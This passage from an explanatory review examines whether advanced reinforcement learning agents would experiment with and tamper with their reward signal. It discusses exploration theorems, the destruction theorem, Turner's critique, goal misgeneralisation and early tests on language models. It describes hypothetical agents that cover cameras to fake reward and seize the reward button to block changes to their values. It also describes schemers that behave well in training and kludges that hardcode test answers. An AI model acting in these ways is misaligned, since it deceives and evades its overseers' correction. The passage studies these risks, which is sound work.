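Theorists responded to these failures by designing agents that explore even when they don't expect it to increase their total discounted reward. To compare these agents, suppose the camera agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.01 and has a daily discount factor of 0.99. A Bayes-optimal agent would never run the paper test, because at that probability the test is worth running only if the discount factor is above 0.9934.

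#### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues extended Thompson sampling from slot machines to any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. An effective horizon covers nearly all the weight of the agent's discounted future rewards. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 days carry 99 per cent of the weight.

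"Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" proves that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. This is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, since the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever as long as they become less and less likely. The proof works because the probability the agent assigns to the true environment never tends to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it as the model to act on and learns its best policy. If a false model predicts a better outcome, the agent eventually draws that model, acts on it and finds that the prediction was wrong. The paper also shows that regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

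In the camera example, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of drawing the proximal model each time. When it does, it covers the camera and tampers for 459 days. If the distal model is true, it gets no reward in that time and so gives up about 275, though it could have found out which model is true in a day.

#### Knowledge-seeking agents and BayesExp

A knowledge-seeking agent, a design by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, has no interest in reward. It chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most about which environment it is in. For an observation that moves its probabilities from w(ν) to w′(ν), the information gain is

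Σ w′(ν) log (w′(ν) / w(ν)),

summed over all environments ν. The agent can't know beforehand which way the evidence will move its beliefs, but it can work out how far it expects them to move.

In the camera example, a conclusive test has an expected information gain of 1 bit if the two models are equally likely and about 0.08 bits if the proximal model has probability 0.01. The ordinary task has an expected gain of zero because both models predict the same reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would therefore hang up the paper immediately unless another action had a higher expected gain.

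BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced, combines the two motives. It normally maximises expected reward, but whenever the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it acts as a knowledge seeker for a whole effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time. With a finite-entropy prior, BayesExp has only a finite amount to learn, so it explores more and more rarely and is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Its threshold would eventually drop below 0.08 bits, and it would then run the paper test. According to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp has to take some exploratory actions even when it knows that they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

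#### Inq

Cohen and colleagues designed Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, to meet the strong standard. Inq considers "expeditions", which are exploratory plans of m steps, for every length m. At each step, it can begin the most informative expedition of any length or continue one that it could have begun earlier. The probability that it takes the next step of a given expedition is

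min{ 1 / (m²(m + 1)), ηG },

where G is the expected information gain of the whole expedition and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Otherwise Inq maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

With η = 1 and information measured in bits, Inq would have at least an 8 per cent chance each day of running the paper test, so it would probably run it within a few weeks, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would never run it.

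Inq's shortfall provably tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that its horizon is bounded, meaning that it does not become ever more farsighted over time. Ordinary geometric discounting satisfies this condition. As with BayesExp, there is only a finite amount to learn, so Inq must eventually learn almost nothing from even the most informative expedition, and therefore from any other plan. Inq then predicts the results of all its options accurately and can choose the best.

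Nobody can run the full version of Inq, because no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in grid worlds with a single dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling agents planned only six steps ahead, so they moved at random when they sampled a world whose dispenser was farther away.

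#### Exploring without a world model

Every agent described so far uses an explicit world model. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) proved a similar guarantee for an agent without one. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts how much reward it will collect after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small constant probability τ it acts at random instead.

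The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays at or below a chosen tolerance ε, provided that τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, τ can be at most 1 in 10,000. The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses about its own future reward must include the correct one, given how the agent itself will behave. This is demanding because the correct hypothesis depends on the agent that holds it, but theorists can satisfy it with an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

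Randomness is essential here. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard for any ε below 1/4. The constant rate matters too. Cohen and colleagues observed that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can miss features that appear only at widely spaced times. If a feature appeared only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent would explore on just one of those steps on average.

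Kim and Lee also repaired an earlier proof that Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning, is optimal. They report that the original proof made unjustified assumptions, which are no longer needed if constant random exploration is added. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) instead proposes that Self-AIXI explore in ways that increase its influence over what it will observe. It claims that the agent still matches AIXI in the limit. However, AIXI itself can perform poorly in the limit in a given environment.

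AIQI matters to the argument about reward because it shows that an agent can perform well without forming explicit hypotheses. With three available actions, it would hang up the paper by chance about once in 30,000 days, or 82 years. It could then learn that tampering increases its reward without representing the distal and proximal models. Premise 1 is therefore not strictly necessary for discovering reward tampering, although an agent that relies on random actions would usually take far longer.

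### The destruction theorem

An agent that explores enough to be sure of missing nothing will eventually try something fatal. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this in 2020. Their proof assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's expected future reward does not approach the maximum, an assumption they call No Heaven. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't reach a position where it will get nearly perfect reward from then on.

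In the theorem, an event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. By the theorem, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in an environment that satisfies No Heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

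If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it had no way to do so. Cohen and colleagues compare such an agent to a patient in a mental hospital where even pens are out of reach.

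#### Why the agent tries everything

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.6 a day and has a switch that sends a surge through its circuits. Each use has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot and otherwise does nothing. The robot has pressed the switch 20 times without gaining anything.

A second possible environment is identical except that the 21st press brings perfect reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must also do well there. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments. If it is in the second one and never presses the switch again, its reward will stay 0.4 below the best possible forever. That would contradict asymptotic optimality, so the robot must press the switch a 21st time.

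The same reasoning applies after every later press, so the robot presses the switch infinitely often unless something stops it first. Its chance of surviving 100 presses is about 37 per cent, its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance approaches zero as the number of presses grows.

The No Heaven assumption rules out the only exception, a robot that already expects perfect reward forever and so would lose nothing by ignoring the switch. According to Cohen and colleagues, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time explore enough to reach the same outcome even without this assumption. Kim and Lee's AIQI is only approximately optimal, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But its random actions include every finite sequence infinitely often, so it would press the switch too.

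In the imagined environment, an untried action leads to very high reward, whereas in the dogmatic prior's pessimistic model it leads to disaster. An agent can rule out either possibility only by trying the action. A Bayesian agent weighs the two possibilities by their probabilities, but an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try the action in case it leads to very high reward, however improbable that is.

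One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. AIXI can also choose not to test such a possibility, and given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

The theorem covers any event, including reward tampering, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would, with probability 1, either interfere with its reward or lose the ability to. Tampering could violate the No Heaven assumption, since an agent that had secured a reading of 1.0 forever would have nearly perfect prospects, but by then the agent would already have tampered. The theorem also implies that the agent would eventually cause any disaster that remained within its reach, whether or not it expected the disaster to bring reward.

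### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues responded with Mentee, an agent that never chooses exploratory actions itself. At each step, Mentee hands control with some probability to a mentor, who might be a person or an existing program. That probability rises with how much Mentee expects to learn about the world and the mentor's policy from watching the mentor act for various lengths of time. The rest of the time, Mentee maximises expected reward under its beliefs.

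They prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor tends to zero and the value of its policy is, in the limit, at least that of the mentor's. As with Inq, the horizon must be bounded. Mentee's hypotheses must also include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its prior must have finite entropy. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, also leaves exploration to a mentor, but it plans only to the end of a short episode. Mentee looks further ahead, so it needs a more complicated exploration schedule.

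The experiment used 10-by-10 grid worlds with reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. They had no access to the mentor's knowledge, so the result mainly shows how much that knowledge helped and that Mentee could use it without copying the mentor's random movements.

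Mentee's guarantee does not make it safe overall. Cohen and colleagues warn that it could generalise badly and end up destroyed while trying to earn reward. It would also still run every experiment that a Bayes-optimal agent would, because when it acts for itself it chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, and that plan can include a test whose result would help it earn more. The mentor replaces only exploration that is not expected to increase reward overall. If the proximal model had a probability of 0.5 and the horizon were long, for example, Mentee would hang up the paper without consulting anyone.

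### An agent with one lifetime

Developers who want a useful agent have little reason to demand asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, since an agent that kept returning to the surge switch would be expensive to own. An advanced agent in the real world is therefore more likely to explore as a Bayes-optimal agent does, when it expects the answer to be worth the risk. No theorem guarantees or rules out that such an agent would test its reward signal. Whether it does depends on how probable it finds the proximal model and how much harm it expects from the test.

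The limit theorems also don't specify timing. If Inq were changed to do only its assigned task for the first billion steps, it would still be strongly asymptotically optimal, because the definition depends only on behavior in the limit. The destruction theorem doesn't specify a time either. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for classes of environments this large.

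The available figures suggest that Inq could take a very long time to make a discovery that requires several steps. Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue an expedition, and for a ten-step expedition the probability that it continues is at most 1 in 1,100 each time. Unless another plan happens to recommend the same actions, the chance of completing the expedition from any given starting point is below 1 in 10³⁰. Inq would reach the paper test quickly because it takes one step, but an experiment that required the agent to build equipment first might not happen within the lifetime of the universe.

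Smaller classes of environments also weaken the theorems. The robot has to keep pressing its switch only if it gives some probability to a world in which the next press brings bliss. An agent whose hypotheses about switches come from physics and engineering might give that world none. The proximal model is different, because an agent that understands cameras has ordinary reasons to consider it.

Cohen and colleagues end their paper by comparing agents to human children. Parents try to arrange a childhood in which a child can recover from nearly every mistake. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. Developers can similarly train an agent in a simulation that they can restart. But an environment in which no mistake is permanent also lets the agent test its reward signal at little risk. If in that environment the agent can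 tamper with the machinery that delivers reward, it may learn that tampering increases its reward before it learns to treat tampering as dangerous.

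## Whether trained systems would explore and pursue reward in this way

AIXI, Inq and Mentee calculate what to do from an explicit set of hypotheses. But developers build most real reinforcement learning agents from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's behaviour earns a high reward, and nobody writes in a prior or a rule for valuing information. Cohen's argument applies to such a network only if training makes it investigate, and do so for the sake of reward. Training could instead produce a network that investigates for some other goal, or one that pursues reward without investigating.

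### Learning to explore across many tasks

A network that trains on one maze can memorise the way out, but a network that faces a new maze each time has to learn how to search.

RL², a meta-learning method that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains networks on this principle. The network has a memory, and at each step it receives its latest observation together with its previous action and reward. The trainers draw a task at random, let the network attempt it several times, and clear the memory only before drawing another task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts. The weights stay fixed while the network works on a task, so it can only keep what it learns about that task in its memory. Early attempts that reveal which actions earn reward increase the reward from later ones, so the training favours networks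 that explore first and exploit afterwards.

Mikulik and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks meta-trained on simple prediction and slot-machine problems behave much like Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal workings were also similar, since each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. This is good evidence that training can produce the behaviour premise 2 describes, at least on problems small enough for researchers to calculate the Bayes-optimal answer.

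The mix of tasks the network trained on effectively serves as its prior. Suppose each training task is a version of the camera example that lasts 1,001 days, and tampering increases reward in 1 per cent of them. A network that runs the paper test on the first day and acts on the result averages a reward of 604 per task, against 600.6 for one that never tests. A perfectly trained network would run the test, but real training relies on noisy samples, which could easily hide an improvement of about half a per cent. If tampering never increases reward in training, the test only loses reward, and training discourages it. If tampering always increases reward, the test is unnecessary, and the network can learn to cover the camera on the first day.

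Meta-learning therefore reinforces this experiment only if tampering works in some training tasks and fails in others, perhaps because staff sometimes discard suspicious readings. Otherwise, the network would run the experiment only if it carried over a habit of experimenting that it learned on other questions.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how far a habit of experimenting can transfer by asking whether an agent could learn it solely from records of an expert's experiments.

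Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with hidden causal links that change every episode. The agent first gets five steps in which it can set variables to chosen values and observe the effects on the others. A cue then indicates one variable, and the agent has to make that variable's value as high as possible. The agent learns by copying training data from an expert program, which sets each variable in turn, works out the links and chooses the best action.

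In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent in episodes where E depended mainly on D, and it still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the target variable its highest value.

This result gives Cohen some support. The agent used the result of its own experiment, although it could have learned from its training data that D never affects E, much as another agent might learn that reward never depends on the camera alone. The comparison is loose, however, because D was one of five variables that the agent routinely set, whereas hanging paper in front of the camera is not on any list of things for an agent to try.

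In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to set each of those once and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

A harder environment comes closer to Cohen's video games, because the agent has to discover what earns reward. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determines the reward, and the agent is rewarded for picking up the object that is unique in that feature. It has three trials in which it can change an object's features with a magic wand, pick one up and see whether it gets a reward. In a final trial without the wand, it must choose among objects that are each unique in a different feature. The agent succeeded with new combinations of features. It also succeeded when all three features required a more difficult experiment, although at most two had in any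 training episode. During training, it also had to predict verbal explanations, such as that shape was the correct feature. Agents trained without these explanations learned and generalised less readily.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. The model could handle episodes in which a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that worked well for the two familiar features.

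All these environments are small, with few possible experiments, and the training data contain an expert's experiments to copy. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train by acting for themselves to generally develop more robust strategies. In the five-variable environment, the agent earns reward only after the experimental phase, so it gives up no reward by experimenting. The results show that a network can learn an experimental routine and use the findings in new situations, but not that it weighs the value of an experiment against what it gives up by experimenting, as premise 2 requires.

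They also separate investigation from the pursuit of reward. Training a network to copy an expert adjusts its weights to match her actions, whatever reward they earned, so the network can become a capable experimenter without being rewarded for experimenting.

### Whether gradient descent finds a scientist

Most training relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that most improves the score. In a forum discussion, two researchers disagreed about which models of the world this search can find. One expected a good search to find any model that a person could think of. The other answered that a search in small steps only finds the easiest model to reach that behaves well, so the result depends heavily on which models the network's design makes easy to reach.

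The more optimistic researcher objected that a search this limited could never reach human-level intelligence, because people generate several hypotheses and design experiments to choose between them. Even in conversation, a listener may think of two things a speaker could have meant and ask which is right. The sceptic agreed that gradient descent is too weak to do science but thought it strong enough to find a network that does, just as evolution produced people without being an intelligent predictor itself.

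They then discussed whether the training method matters. In Q-learning, a network learns to predict the future reward from each action, and is trained as if its own estimate for the next situation were correct. The optimist suspected that this would make a network less likely to consider rival estimates. He thought a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network's choices directly, could produce a network that compares several models of the world before each action. The sceptic thought the difference was minor because both kinds of network can represent any policy and receive similar feedback.

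By the end, both accepted that gradient descent could produce a network that forms and compares hypotheses, which makes premise 1 plausible for trained systems. The sceptic's point about accessible solutions still applies to goals. If several goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, the network will probably end up with one that gradient descent reaches easily.

### What reward does to a network

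Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent's goal is unlikely to be reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly.

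His essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not use a world model. In the simplest of these, an agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward R, and training changes the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

Here α sets the size of the step, b is the reward the agent usually gets, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. If an action leads to more reward than b, the agent becomes more likely to take it in similar situations. The rule uses R to change the network, but the network doesn't have to represent R or aim for it.

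Suppose a single weight holds the log-odds of tampering with the camera. With α = 0.1, a reward of 1.0 from tampering and a usual reward of 0.6, each act of tampering raises the odds by about 4 per cent. If the odds start at 1 in 1,000 and b stays at 0.6, the agent must tamper more than 170 times before it is as likely to tamper as not. By contrast, a Bayesian agent with odds of 32 to 1 against the proximal model came to favor it after a single test. A meta-trained network could also react immediately, because it can store what it learns about a task in memory without changing its weights.

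Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations about trash precede the reward, so training strengthens them. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but training has not strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Turner tells people who expect the robot to start thinking about reward early on that it might equally well start thinking about the blue walls of the room it works in.

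The blue walls are a poor comparison for reward if training is varied, because reward depends on how well the robot does its job and the color of the walls does not. Turner concedes that an agent trained on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might develop reward-based thinking because reward is what the tasks have in common. Cohen expects advanced agents to come from this kind of training.

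Turner also disputes two general arguments that training must produce a reward optimizer. One relies on theorems that certain algorithms converge on the best policy for their reward. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a rewarding state back to every state that leads to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would eventually send the agent there. The theorems require much more exploration than a real agent could survive, so Turner thinks we can't infer from them whether such an agent would pursue its reward signal.

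The other argument is that training selects for agents that get reward. Turner replies that this gives agents that want reward no advantage over agents that want what comes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This reply is convincing as long as nothing in training separates reward from the task. But if agents can earn reward by tampering during training, agents that tamper earn more than agents that only do the task. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand what pressing it would do.

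He expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward, as he thinks people do. If people could have either a pizza they wouldn't enjoy or the enjoyment without the pizza, he believes most would take the enjoyment unless they were very hungry.

Turner has since abandoned one of his arguments, which was that an agent has no knowledge of reward early in training, when its main goals form. Language models first learn about reward from text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce it without some further cause.

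His argument is also less secure for other kinds of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction does rank its plans by reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects powerful AI to use algorithms of this kind. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with those who think future systems will have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with today's language models. But such a planner still acts on its own prediction of reward. If that prediction follows the distal model, the planner will expect a reward of 0.6 with the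 paper in place, so it will need some other reason to try putting it there.

### The monk who declines

The monk who refuses narcotics understands how the drug would change his goals, and he judges that change by his current goals. Turner applies the same reasoning to his robot. If it cares about putting trash away, it will foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that it would then put less trash in the can.

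An experiment with tampering could change what the agent values as well as what it knows. Good's proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility assumes that only the agent's knowledge changes, so it doesn't apply here. Suppose an agent values its completed work at 0.6 a day and thinks the experiment has a probability c of permanently turning it into an agent that only tampers. With H days left, the expected loss is 0.6cH by the agent's current values. It doesn't value the extra reward, so it should refuse if c is above zero. A longer horizon gives it more reason to refuse, whereas it gives a reward maximiser more reason to test if there are no traps or shutdown.

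In the discussion under *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defended his reply that the agent's ultimate reasons don't matter with a comparison. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, an observer could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. The commenter who had described the monk answered that competent agents learn from experience how to achieve their goals, but need not learn the goals themselves that way. The monk, for example, could use everything he knows about drugs to avoid them.

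Another commenter argued that reward maximisers would not be the best video game players, because a highly capable one would tamper with the score and stop playing properly, while a less capable one would lose to someone who enjoys the game. But if the training process counts points gained by tampering, the tamperer scores higher than the fair player. If nobody can tamper during training, a maximiser and an equally skilled fair player get the same score. Training favours the fair player only if developers notice tampering and penalise it.

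### When a score is only evidence

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen gave a more general reply to Turner, arguing that an agent that works out its goal afresh in each new game must treat some observation as evidence about that goal. Cohen calls that observation reward, whatever the agent's motives. The observation reaches the agent through a physical process, so the agent can interfere with it. For example, a chatbot might learn what to do from a user saying "perfect, that's great". If it considers different explanations of what produces those words, one is that it can control what the microphone picks up.

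Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. Where others say that a chess program simply wants to win, he would say it believes that reward comes from winning. He considers the two descriptions equivalent but prefers his own because it highlights the very strong built-in bias the program must have towards that one hypothesis.

His argument is weakest where it moves from evidence about a goal to the goal itself. A doctor uses a thermometer reading as evidence of fever, but doesn't try to cure her patient by putting the thermometer in cold water. An agent could likewise use its score only as evidence. Suppose the agent in the game with four equally likely scoring rules wants to play well by whichever rule applies. If it plays to one rule and scores 1, it knows it has found the right one. If it instead writes a 1 onto the display, it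 would see that 1 under any of the four rules, so each still has a probability of 1/4. Such an agent would run many experiments to find the rule but gain nothing by faking the result.

Cohen could answer that nothing in training would make the agent treat its score as evidence. As long as the agent can't interfere with the display, it behaves the same whether it wants a high score or uses the score as evidence, so training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Turner and Cohen make different predictions, neither of them proven. Turner expects goals to form around whatever the network was already computing when the reward arrived. Cohen expects the agent to pursue reward, because successful policies have that in common when the tasks are varied enough.

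The two sides make different predictions about the paper test:

| What the agent pursues | Why it might run the test | What it would do if tampering works |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | To find out whether tampering pays | Tamper, if it can avoid shutdown |
| Good work, with the score as evidence | To check whether the score is reliable | Disregard readings from a covered camera |
| Good work, and it wants to keep that goal | It would avoid the test if reward could change its goal | Stay away from the button, or try to control it |
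| Habits that scored well in training | Only if the test resembled something that had paid before | Tamper more often, if training continues |

If an agent covered its camera, that would not establish that it wants reward, because a careful worker might do the same once to check the equipment. The agent's next actions would be better evidence of its motive, especially if it could choose between a faked high score and finishing the job.

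### Goal misgeneralisation

Sometimes an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one example, an agent in a video game gets a reward for reaching a star that is always on the right of the screen. When the designers move the star to the left, the agent still goes right.

Cohen reads this as a failure to form and test hypotheses. "Reach the star" and "go right" fit the training data equally well, so the agent should try whichever seems more plausible and change course if it gets no reward. Over ten attempts with the star on the left, an agent that initially considered both equally likely would average 9.5 successes, while one that always went right would have none. Cohen expects agents to be less capable if they are sure of one explanation when another fits their experience equally well. He acknowledges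 that in some of these experiments the agent probably can't see its reward after training and so can't correct itself, which he thinks would also limit its usefulness in some settings.

During training, however, going right and reaching the star earn the same reward. A network that always goes right does as well as one that can test both explanations, so training does nothing to preserve the ability to test. Developers who want a versatile agent will create that ability by moving the star around, but they have much less reason to vary the relationship between the box and the camera. An agent might learn to question everything about its tasks except how its reward reaches it, which would make it wrong about the cause of its reward but much safer.

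### The comparison with evolution

Turner's main counterexample to the selection argument is evolution. It selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they passed on, directly or through relatives, but people do not generally try to maximise it. Many people who understand evolution use contraception. Selection for one thing can therefore produce agents that want something else, even when they know what they were selected for.

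Cohen considers evolution a slow, crude optimiser that is still adapting humans. People do fairly well by the standard of genetic fitness, and he expects that many more generations would produce more people who pursue it explicitly. Reinforcement learning algorithms should discard less successful policies much faster than evolution does. They can also train on situations that have never happened. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but an algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance.

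The last point is important, but whether the algorithm learns to tamper then depends on its world model. Suppose it simulates tampering with the camera and predicts the resulting reward. A proximal model predicts 1.0 instead of the usual 0.6, so the algorithm trains the policy to tamper, while a distal model predicts no gain. Simulated practice makes the policy better at pursuing whatever the model predicts will produce reward, but it can't reveal that the model is wrong.

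*Two notions of a goal* objects to the evolution comparison for a different reason. People are born with very few specific goals, such as a baby's urge to suckle, and learn most of the rest from feedback during their lives. A person's learning would therefore be a closer comparison for a trained network, and the evidence from it is mixed. Most people don't organise their lives around stimulating their brain's reward system, but some drug users come close.

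### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent

An agent that keeps learning while it works would normally correct its mistakes about unfamiliar things. Byrnes pointed out in 2025 that as soon as such an agent does something unfamiliar, it gets training on it. He named two exceptions, which are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids because it doesn't want to learn from them.

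The monk uses the second exception. He avoids the drug, so it never reshapes him, and his goals can remain stable even though he keeps learning from everything else. An agent would need considerable foresight to do this, because it would have to form the proximal model, work out how reward changes its weights and recognise the danger before it had much experience of tampering. An agent that came across the button earlier could develop a desire to press it before it understood why it might want to refuse.

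Random exploration makes it harder for an agent to avoid pressing the button. Suppose the training algorithm replaces one action in 1,000 with a random choice among ten. If the agent stays next to the button, it will press the button by accident about once in 10,000 steps. But if the agent stays far enough away that pressing the button would take five particular random actions in a row, the chance at any given time falls to 1 in 10²⁰.

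These considerations apply only while training continues. *Two notions of a goal* observes that an agent whose training has stopped only chooses actions, while a continual learner, such as a person, also has its motives shaped. Once the weights are fixed, tampering can no longer change what the agent is through training, so the monk's reason for refusing no longer applies. But an agent that never wanted reward still has no reason to accept.

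Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the 2022 essay, said that an AI would probably want to control the reward button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He called this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. An agent might therefore take over the reward machinery without ever running an experiment to test whether tampering increases its reward.

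Developers could decide when reward stops shaping the agent's desires, but Byrnes sees dangers either way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he suggests that the main problem with too much shaping is specification gaming, where the agent exploits flaws in what the designers reward. With too little shaping, the agent's desires may depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, or may extend to new concepts in unexpected ways. The monk's method of protecting his goals would also protect a goal that an agent picked up by accident.

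### Which motivations training selects for

Recent work has tried to predict a system's motives without assuming that it must want reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* asks which patterns of thought would lead training to preserve them, so that they still influence the system's behaviour after its developers release it. The post describes three candidates:

- "Fitness-seekers" want that influence for its own sake, or want something that leads to it, such as reward.
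- "Schemers" want it as a means to some long-term goal, and behave well in training in order to get it.
- "Kludges" are collections of aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program.

If a single behaviour does best in training, an ideal example of any of these types would behave that way. They would also all exploit a flawed reward when they could, so seeing a system do so does not reveal its motive. Their behaviour could differ after release. According to the post, a competent reward-seeker would probably find creative new ways of getting what it wants as opportunities appear, but a kludge is unlikely to succeed with strategies very different from those it used in training.

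Cohen's agent is a fitness-seeker that pursues reward. A schemer might also investigate how its developers measure reward, but mainly to learn how to pass their tests. If training produces mostly kludges, the systems may exploit many small flaws in their reward without looking for what those flaws have in common.

The post warns that its model leaves out the effects of reflection, which might be the main source of AI motives. A system that reflected on its aims could settle on one of them or on something else. The post also predicts that motives will change after release as systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other.

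Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it trains on text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Whether the system tampers with its reward would then depend largely on what that character would do. Turner is similarly concerned that models may learn from their training text that clever AIs always want reward, and then act that way. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. If they are right, adding such examples could make a system less willing to tamper even if its developers left the reward unchanged.

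## Tests of hypothesis-forming, experimentation and reward tampering in current systems

Researchers can test some of the claims in this debate on language models, which run experiments by typing commands, making moves in games or asking for results. Some studies test how well models investigate something unfamiliar, which is relevant to premises 1, 2 and 4. Others test what models do when they can influence their own reward. Cohen's prediction combines the two, because his agent investigates the reward itself.

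### Finding hidden rules

Late in 2024, most language models were poor at discovering even simple rules. *Numberwang* describes a pilot test of 11 models on 10 hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. One rule was that a list must contain an odd number of odd numbers. For each rule, a model saw three lists that followed it. The model then had up to 19 rounds in which it could propose five lists and learn which of them followed the rule. On average, the models found about one of the 10 rules, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four.

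In about a quarter of cases, models failed to answer in the required format. Otherwise, the main failure was confirmation bias. Although instructed to look for evidence against their hypotheses, the models did so inconsistently, and some added special cases to a failing hypothesis instead of dropping it. An agent with this habit that believed the distal model could keep seeing the box and its reward agree without ever hanging up the paper to test that belief.

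Newer models do much better on a task of comparable size. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and six language models a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could switch it on. Depending on the rule, the machine needed either any one nexiom or all of them on it together. Each person or model could test any combination of objects and choose when to stop, and then had to name the nexioms and the rule.

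The "all" rule is harder because a nexiom does nothing by itself, and a pair that works could also be explained by either object working alone. The table shows the number of trials in which the investigator got both the objects and the rule right.

| Investigator | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
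| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

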